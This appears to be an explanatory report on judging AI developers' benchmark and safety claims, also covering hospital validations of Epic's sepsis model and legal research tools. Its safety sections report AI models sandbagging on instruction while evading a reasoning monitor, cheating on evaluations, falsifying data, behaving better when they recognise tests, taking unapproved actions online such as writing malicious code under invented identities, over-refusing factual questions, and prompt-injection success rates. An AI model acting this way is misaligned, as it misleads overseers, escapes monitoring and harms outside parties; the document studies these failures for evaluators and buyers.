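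Training for public tests would explain part of this pattern, since developers couldn't have trained on PortBench or on the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used. But the hacking challenges are public, and DeepSeek did badly on them too. The model may also be better at answering questions than at long tasks with tools. CAISI also gave every model the same generic harness, which may have suited some better than others.

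The lag of eight months depends on how CAISI combines the tests. It uses a method from school testing called item response theory, which gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus should succeed about three-quarters of the time. The formula gives each model a single ability, though the table shows that the gap varies widely between kinds of task. CAISI weights five fields equally, but a buyer who needs only mathematics would see no lag in DeepSeek's model,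 while one who needs programs rewritten would see a large one.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, followed the same pattern in July 2026. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, with "capability roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding and reproduced its scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. But on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and even the older Opus 4.6 did much better than GLM-5.2. CAISI did not repeat Z.ai's comparison, which had assumed similar token use, so these results count against the general claim more than against any score Z.ai published.

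In the same assessment, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who didn't use the prompt would have found a gap between their scores and the developer's, and might have mistaken it for inflation.

A government tester may have interests of its own. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and its parent agency, NIST, says President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned it to work with leading American developers. When CAISI announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, it emphasised that they lagged behind American ones and might threaten national security. Outsiders can't repeat PortBench, the test that most weakened both companies' coding claims.

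However, several of CAISI's findings favoured the Chinese companies. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, as CAISI had, and to the slightly older Opus 4.5 on longer ones. The two institutes sometimes work together, so the British result is weaker support for CAISI's than one from a tester with no ties to either government would be.

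### Faithful repeats of a flawed test

When an outsider's score matches the developer's, a buyer learns that the developer reported the result correctly, but any faults in the test affect both scores. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. OpenAI's 25.2% for o3 and Epoch AI's 10% both came from the uncorrected version, and even matching scores would not have exposed the errors.

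SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 of its 500 tasks, which leaves 418. Vals AI later measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, or 485 tasks, so the model must have solved at least about 67 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed some of the requirements missing from the descriptions, or it may have seen the solutions in training. Vals AI's independence from Anthropic doesn't help a buyer tell which. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

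Even a sound task can have a passing standard that is too low for a buyer's purposes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), people who maintain the software projects reviewed code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic checks. They would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. If that rate held for a model that scored 60%, only about 30% of its attempts would be usable without changes. The code came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Unlike human programmers, the agents also couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what they can do.

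## How to read developers' safety claims

On tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, developers may prefer a low score, because a high one can delay a release or require them to add expensive safeguards. Readers should therefore worry less that the developer inflated the score and more that it didn't try hard enough to get a high one. Other safety claims are about behaviour, such as a claim that a model never makes unauthorised purchases. The evidence for these claims is that nobody found a failure, so their reliability depends on how thoroughly someone looked for one.

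### Low scores from weak tests

Under-elicitation means testing a system in a way that doesn't reveal everything it can do. OpenAI acknowledges this risk in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, where it calls its results on dangerous abilities a "lower bound" that better prompts, longer runs or further training might exceed.

Tests can greatly understate what a model can do, because testers usually save money by limiting how many tokens it may use on each task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute and the security company Irregular raised these limits for hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so an attacker could afford more computing than many testers allow.

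AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the effect of a higher token limit on a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the leading models' estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. Readers therefore need to know whether a score was still rising when the testers stopped, because if it was, it shows only the minimum the model can do.

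Safety training can also lower a model's score without removing the ability being tested. A model that refuses a virology question normally gets no credit for it, although someone who got past its safeguards might get the answer. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct. On 322 virology questions, this raised Astra's score from 55.8% to 63.1%. The higher figure probably overstates Astra's ability, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but in a test of danger, overestimating ability is safer than underestimating it.

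A model could underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment shows that OpenAI would struggle to notice if Astra underperformed on purpose, but not that Astra would do so without being told to.

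Other errors inflate scores. A model that cheats successfully on a test looks more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes models that searched the internet for solutions or attacked the testing software instead of the intended target. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews the transcripts of its published tests by hand to remove successful cheats. Asking the models isn't enough, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

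### What a test with no failures can prove

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model with no failures in 300 trials could have a true failure rate of up to about 1%. A company that sends it 10,000 requests a day might see 100 failures a day. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

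Tests with few runs can miss rare failures. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 300 runs, it would have had about a 60% chance of finding no falsified data.

The formula covers only trials like those in the test. OpenAI (2025) tested models for scheming, meaning deception in pursuit of a goal, by running each of 13 invented scenarios 100 times. A model that never schemed in those 1,300 runs would have a failure rate of at most about 0.2% in those 13 scenarios. But if the scenarios were a random sample of all the situations a buyer cares about, the same result would still allow for scheming in up to 21% of those situations, no matter how many more times the scenarios were run.

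### Why attack success rates need a number of attempts

Buyers should expect determined attackers to succeed sometimes. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the level of protection varied between companies. Asking how much effort an attack takes is therefore more useful than asking whether one can succeed.

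An attacker can try again after failing. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. One developer could report the 1% and another the 63% for equally secure systems.

OpenAI's card for Astra reports both kinds of rate for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. The security company Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attempts explains only part of the gap between OpenAI's figure and Gray Swan's for Astra, because if each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least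 one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only 3.1% of the time. The rest presumably comes from differences between the attacks.

If every attempt in Gray Swan's test had the same chance of success, Sol's 27.0% would correspond to 2.1% per attempt, and Astra's 8.5% to 0.6%. A vendor that advertised Sol's 2.1% would then seem to a buyer to have a safer product than one that advertised Astra's 8.5%, although attacks on Sol would succeed more than three times as often.

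A buyer can't rely on this conversion for a real product, because attempts may not be independent. If attackers always succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others, the rate would be 8.5% whether they made one attempt or 15. Developers should therefore publish rates for several numbers of attempts, as Gray Swan did for 1, 10 and 15.

The choice of attacks also affects the results. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models tasked with defeating GPT models. OpenAI points out that its older models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to beat them, so part of Astra's improvement over them comes from how OpenAI built the test. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which at least makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to resist one attacker's style.

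Buyers also need to know which safeguards were on. OpenAI put its models through simulated office work and counted unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions on when to ask for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With those instructions, as users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Sol's rate is more than five times Astra's in the first row but less than three times in the second. The second row is closer to what a customer would get from upgrading.

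### What developers disclose about biological and chemical tests

A reporting standard can specify which details readers need from developers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover what threat the test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform, how well the model did and with what uncertainty, how people or other systems did on the same test, and how the developer reached its conclusion. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

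In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report for at least one test, but the reporting on individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a test with long answers. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in Google's met 5 of 19.

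All three developers used versions of the same virology test but left out different details. Google gave the margin of error but no scores for human experts, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. All three missed the same seven criteria. In particular, none showed an example question, fully described how it elicited the model's abilities, or stated what results would have changed its conclusion.

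A test's format can affect whether it shows a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test created by SecureBio, which suggests no increase in danger. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later ran both models in a harder format, where they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models were already near the highest score it allowed. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the easier one to hide anything.

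Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Its chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of experts. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test because they took a harder format than Gemini did.

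Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed, so other developers' reports from that time were probably worse. All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might judge some criteria differently. They invited the companies to dispute their findings before publication.

OpenAI's 2026 card for Astra fills some of the gaps. For the virology test, OpenAI now uses SecureBio's harder format and gives the number of questions, the scoring rule, the average score of 36 experts (22.1%) and the score it treats as a warning sign (31%). Astra scored 55.8%, far above both.

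The card also shows why readers should watch for changes in a developer's tests. OpenAI classes Astra as "High" risk in biology but not "Critical", because Astra stayed below the warning level on all four current tests for "Critical" risk. Three of those tests were new, and OpenAI was retiring two older ones. A developer could make such a change to avoid an inconvenient result, but OpenAI reported the results of the retired tests one last time, so readers can check whether they would have led to a different conclusion.

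### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

A competitor has an incentive to find faults in a developer's model, so it should be less likely than the developer to run weak tests. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The reasoning model o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI wrote that these findings largely matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic's tests therefore gave outsiders independent confirmation of weaknesses OpenAI knew about, and also covered some unusual situations OpenAI hadn't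 prioritized.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at keeping secrets from users but refused up to 70% of questions on its hallucination tests. They scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on one set of jailbreaks, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of this gap came from the automated grader's mistakes. In one case, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing outright but failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully. OpenAI's correction is more believable because it reduced the company's lead over a rival.

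The scores still don't give a fair ranking. OpenAI developed almost all of the scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, which should favour Claude, but it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. In a test where models had to tutor maths without giving away answers, OpenAI left out a separate channel for developers' instructions because Claude had no equivalent. o3 scored above 98% with that channel, so the shared conditions understated how well it could perform for real customers, who can use the channel.

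OpenAI also knew its own models much better than Anthropic's, and said this made an exact comparison difficult. A rival may want to find faults but lack the experience with a model to expose them. Anthropic's researchers were also cautious about the methods. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes them as calling the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature."

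### What outside testers added in 2026

AISI's tests of Astra were less reassuring than some of OpenAI's. In one test, OpenAI set very difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, though OpenAI warned that the test covered only two planted targets. In AISI's simulation, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the intended task in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by writing malicious code for a public software project and inventing identities to get it accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

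OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these figures in its own card. About three weeks later, AISI added that Astra did this more often than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI had introduced Astra as better aligned than Sol. Both can be true because they come from different tests, but a buyer who had read only OpenAI's summary would have expected Astra to improve on Sol here too. The 2 in 500 figure is also useful to customers because it suggests that clear limits in the instructions prevent most of this behaviour.

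On another question, AISI's results supported part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, but AISI didn't have time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks.

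Outside tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody was trying to measure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine July test of hacking ability that went wrong. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. AISI counted 19 cases of unapproved action on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to the technical paper as quoted by Willison. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on a code-sharing site and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project. AISI knows of no resulting harm. Customers don't normally use models under these conditions, so the count isn't an estimate of how often a product would do this.

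### Models that recognise a test

All of these results apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Independent testers have this problem as much as developers do.

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of test runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. If the testers measure a failure rate of $m$, the rate in real use will be

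$$\frac{m}{1-r}$$

If the model recognises half of the runs as tests and never fails in those, its real failure rate is twice the measured one. If it recognises 95%, the real rate is 20 times the measured one. If 300 runs produce no failures but the model recognised half of them, only the other 150 are evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the real failure rate rises from 1% to 2%.

Nobody knows $r$, because testers can count only the cases where a model writes down its suspicion. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

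Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's simulated internet was real. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was simulated, the 60 cases in 499 would exaggerate the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly decided that real systems were simulated and then attacked them. AISI's follow-up on the July incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person didn't reduce its attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so a reader can't be sure how much safer they are.

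One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to be chance. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

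This is better evidence than a staged scenario, but some of the drop in flags could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's.

### Reasons for secrecy and what confidential review can settle

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details of safety tests. Reed and colleagues suggest that a full account of how testers got dangerous answers from a model could help attackers or give away commercially valuable methods. Published test questions could also end up in models' training data, making later results less reliable. A developer can often address these concerns by publishing a single example with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats.

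When details are too sensitive to publish, Reed and colleagues recommend that an independent reviewer see everything and state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. STREAM accepts such a statement in place of the withheld details. This addresses the worry about weak elicitation fairly well, because an expert reviewer can say whether the prompts were sensible and the computing power sufficient without revealing either.

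Readers can't check the reviewer's work when a review is confidential, and the reviewer may depend on the developer for payment or access. Reviewers can also vouch only for what they saw. Apollo had two days to read Astra's reasoning but no access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. If two developers use different reviewers, a buyer can't tell whether both models faced equally hard tests.

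Many of the missing details aren't sensitive. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many questions a test had, how experts scored, how many attempts an attack rate covers or which safeguards were on. A buyer can reasonably ask for all of these, and security is a poor reason for a developer to refuse.

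## How deployed products have performed against their vendors' figures

A buyer can also check a vendor's figure through external validation, which means measuring the product where people use it, against an outcome the vendor didn't choose. Hospitals have repeatedly done this for a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their results range from worse than chance to better than the vendor's figure.

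### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. Its sepsis model, first released in 2018, uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call Epic's model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

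Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. To see what this measures, pick at random one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't. If their scores are $S_1$ and $S_0$, then

$$AUC = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0)$$

The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of sepsis patients flagged against the share of other patients flagged at every possible threshold, so it doesn't depend on which threshold a hospital picks. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks sepsis patients above other patients has an AUC of 1.

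In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a check of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations there and found an AUC of 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the hospital's alert threshold of 6. The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83% of the others alone (its specificity). Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, a share called the positive predictive value (PPV). About 7% of all the patients had sepsis, so for 1,000 patients these rates mean roughly:

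| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to look into 181 alerts to find 23 cases, and the model would miss 47. (The PPV here is nearer 13% than 12% because the true prevalence was slightly below 7%.)

MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) described the AUC of 0.63 as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time, a common misreading. In the table, the model classifies 795 of 1,000 patients correctly, or 80%. A program that never gave an alert would classify 930 correctly. When a condition is rare, a vendor can truthfully advertise high accuracy for a product that detects hardly any of the patients who have it.

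Many of the alerts also concerned patients whom doctors were already treating. Of the 6,971 patients the model flagged, only 183, or about one in 38, had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics promptly. Those 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's objections that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and had used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team screening widely. Epic also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour. The threshold objection is fair for the PPV, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. But the threshold can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

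Epic had told customers about the false alarms. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) cites an Epic report that gave a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4%, or about five false alarms for every real case. Michigan had about seven, at a slightly higher threshold. A hospital that read the whole report would have been less surprised by Michigan's results than one that looked only at the AUC.

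### How much of the gap came from the definition

Epic built its model to predict which patients hospitals would bill for sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and tried to exclude alerts that came too late. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He also argued that a definition based on billing is of little use to hospitals and patients.

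A later study measured how much timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital and changed only which of the model's scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
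| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did better than Epic had reported under the most generous rule and slightly worse than chance under the strictest. Among patients who developed sepsis, 85% had treatment or a diagnostic test ordered before they met the formal criteria, so the difference between the last two rows affects most cases.

The likely cause is label leakage. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them. The model would then appear to have predicted what the doctor already thought. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that the records reflected doctors' suspicions in this way, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because any model has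 less information earlier in a patient's stay.

Two studies that defined sepsis as Epic did came closer to Epic's figure, as we would expect if the definition caused most of the gap. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and Gerac, 2023) used diagnosis codes at one large hospital and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) used diagnosis codes at five Colorado hospitals and found 0.73, a little below Epic's range, although one author worked for Epic. The model still did better than the hospitals' existing warning score, which had an AUC of 0.62. But it typically reached its alert threshold seven hours after staff had first ordered a blood test for lactate, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

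Nothing in these studies suggests that Epic miscalculated or invented its figure. An outsider who repeated its analysis with the same definition would probably have confirmed it. But hospitals wanted a warning before doctors suspected sepsis, and they couldn't tell whether they would get one from an AUC that also counted later alerts as successes.

### How much came from the patients

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. Michigan's academic hospital treats many such patients, which may have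 made sepsis harder to predict there.

The clearest evidence comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model at four American health systems using the same definition of sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the highest result was better than Epic had claimed. Since the model and the definition were the same everywhere, the spread must come from differences between the hospitals, in their patients or in how their staff test, treat and record.

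Other comparisons differ from the vendor's own test in several ways at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. The model flagged only 14.7% of sepsis cases in the six hours before they began, and 7.6% of its alerts were followed by sepsis within that time. The researchers think the patients' backgrounds contributed, since most were Hispanic or Black and probably unlike the patients Epic had used. But they also used a newer definition of sepsis than Epic had, and they didn't report how accurate the alerts were for each group. When they counted sepsis at any point in the visit, the share of cases flagged rose to 41.5%, and the share of alerts that were for patients with sepsis rose to 31.4%.

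Hospitals can get very different PPVs even if the model works equally well in all of them. If $s$ is sensitivity, $c$ is specificity and $\pi$ is the share of patients with sepsis, then

$$PPV = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

At the sensitivity and specificity measured in Michigan, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 13% when 7% of patients have sepsis. It would be 30% if 18% had sepsis, as in the Colorado study. A hospital looking at another hospital's PPV should therefore ask how common sepsis was there.

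### A second version whose figures held up

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different kind of model. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis (Sepsis-3) instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues that this version had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88, with a PPV of 14% to 20% at a threshold that catches 60% of cases.

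Three studies published in 2026 tested these claims in six health systems. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, covered the Tufts hospitals near Boston, Dutta and colleagues covered Mass General Brigham, and Wong and colleagues covered the other four. All used Sepsis-3, and the PPVs are for thresholds that catch about 60% of cases:

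| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | PPV | Retrained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | Yes |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | Yes |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | Yes |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | Yes |
| Mass General Brigham | 2.9% | 0.89 | 20% | Yes |
| Tufts | 3.3% | 0.86 | 14.5% | No |

Every AUC is within or above Epic's ranges, except Michigan's, which is 0.01 below the lower range. Most of the PPVs also match or exceed Epic's. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so they had no obvious reason to flatter Epic. The Tufts result is useful because that hospital group used the model without retraining it, and a buyer might otherwise suspect that the good results elsewhere depended on local work.

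The second version also did better than the first at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites. When they counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Leakage therefore seems to be a much smaller problem than in the first version. Using Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order.

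Hospitals should still expect worse performance than an AUC of 0.9 might suggest, because at least 74% of flagged patients in every system didn't have sepsis. The headline figures also overstate the model's performance for several reasons, some of which may apply to Epic's own figures.

Epic's sepsis model can't produce reliable scores in the first hour, before a blood count is available. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of all cases.

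Most of the patients are also easy to rank. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. These patients were sicker and more alike, and they are the ones ward staff would be watching.

The AUC also depends on whether researchers evaluate performance per patient or per prediction. The usual method takes each patient's highest score, but staff see a stream of scores and alerts. Tuttle and colleagues also tested, hour by hour, whether a recent high score meant sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alerts muted later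 correct ones. Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions of sepsis within four hours. They pooled scores from the whole stay, while Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour, which may explain part of the difference.

Using the model can also raise its measured performance. A patient counts as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk but found no change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals switched versions. Tufts and Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by running the model silently, so staff never saw the scores. A hospital considering the model can do the same before turning on alerts.

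None of these figures measures whether patients live longer. Cull and colleagues compared deaths before and after their hospital switched on alerts from the first version. Among patients with high scores who hadn't yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. Epic cited published benefits of this kind in its response to the study by Kamran and colleagues, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A mediocre predictor could save lives if it makes staff act faster. But Cull and colleagues studied one hospital without a control group, and Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no patient did better.

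Most of this good news applies only to the second version of Epic's sepsis model. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used that version, while more than 100 still used the first.

### Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes three companies that sold AI tools for legal research in 2023. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, and Thomson Reuters of avoiding them, by having the model look up documents before it answers. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In the paper's preregistered tests, the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than the general chatbot GPT-4.

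A difference in definition may explain part of this gap. LexisNexis's promise was about citations, and a tool can cite a real case and still give a wrong answer, so the rate of bad answers doesn't prove that promise false. A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement could easily miss the distinction, though. The choice of questions could also have affected the rates, since harder questions than customers usually ask would produce more errors. But a claim to have eliminated hallucinations covers every question, so neither explanation makes it true. Unlike Epic's AUC, it was an exaggeration under any ordinary definition.

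More recent marketing is harder to refute because it contains fewer numbers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examines tools that compare the laws of all fifty American states. Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, advertises "comprehensive reports" and savings of hours or days, and LexisNexis says its tool does in minutes what used to take weeks. Neither statement includes an error rate that a law firm could try to reproduce.

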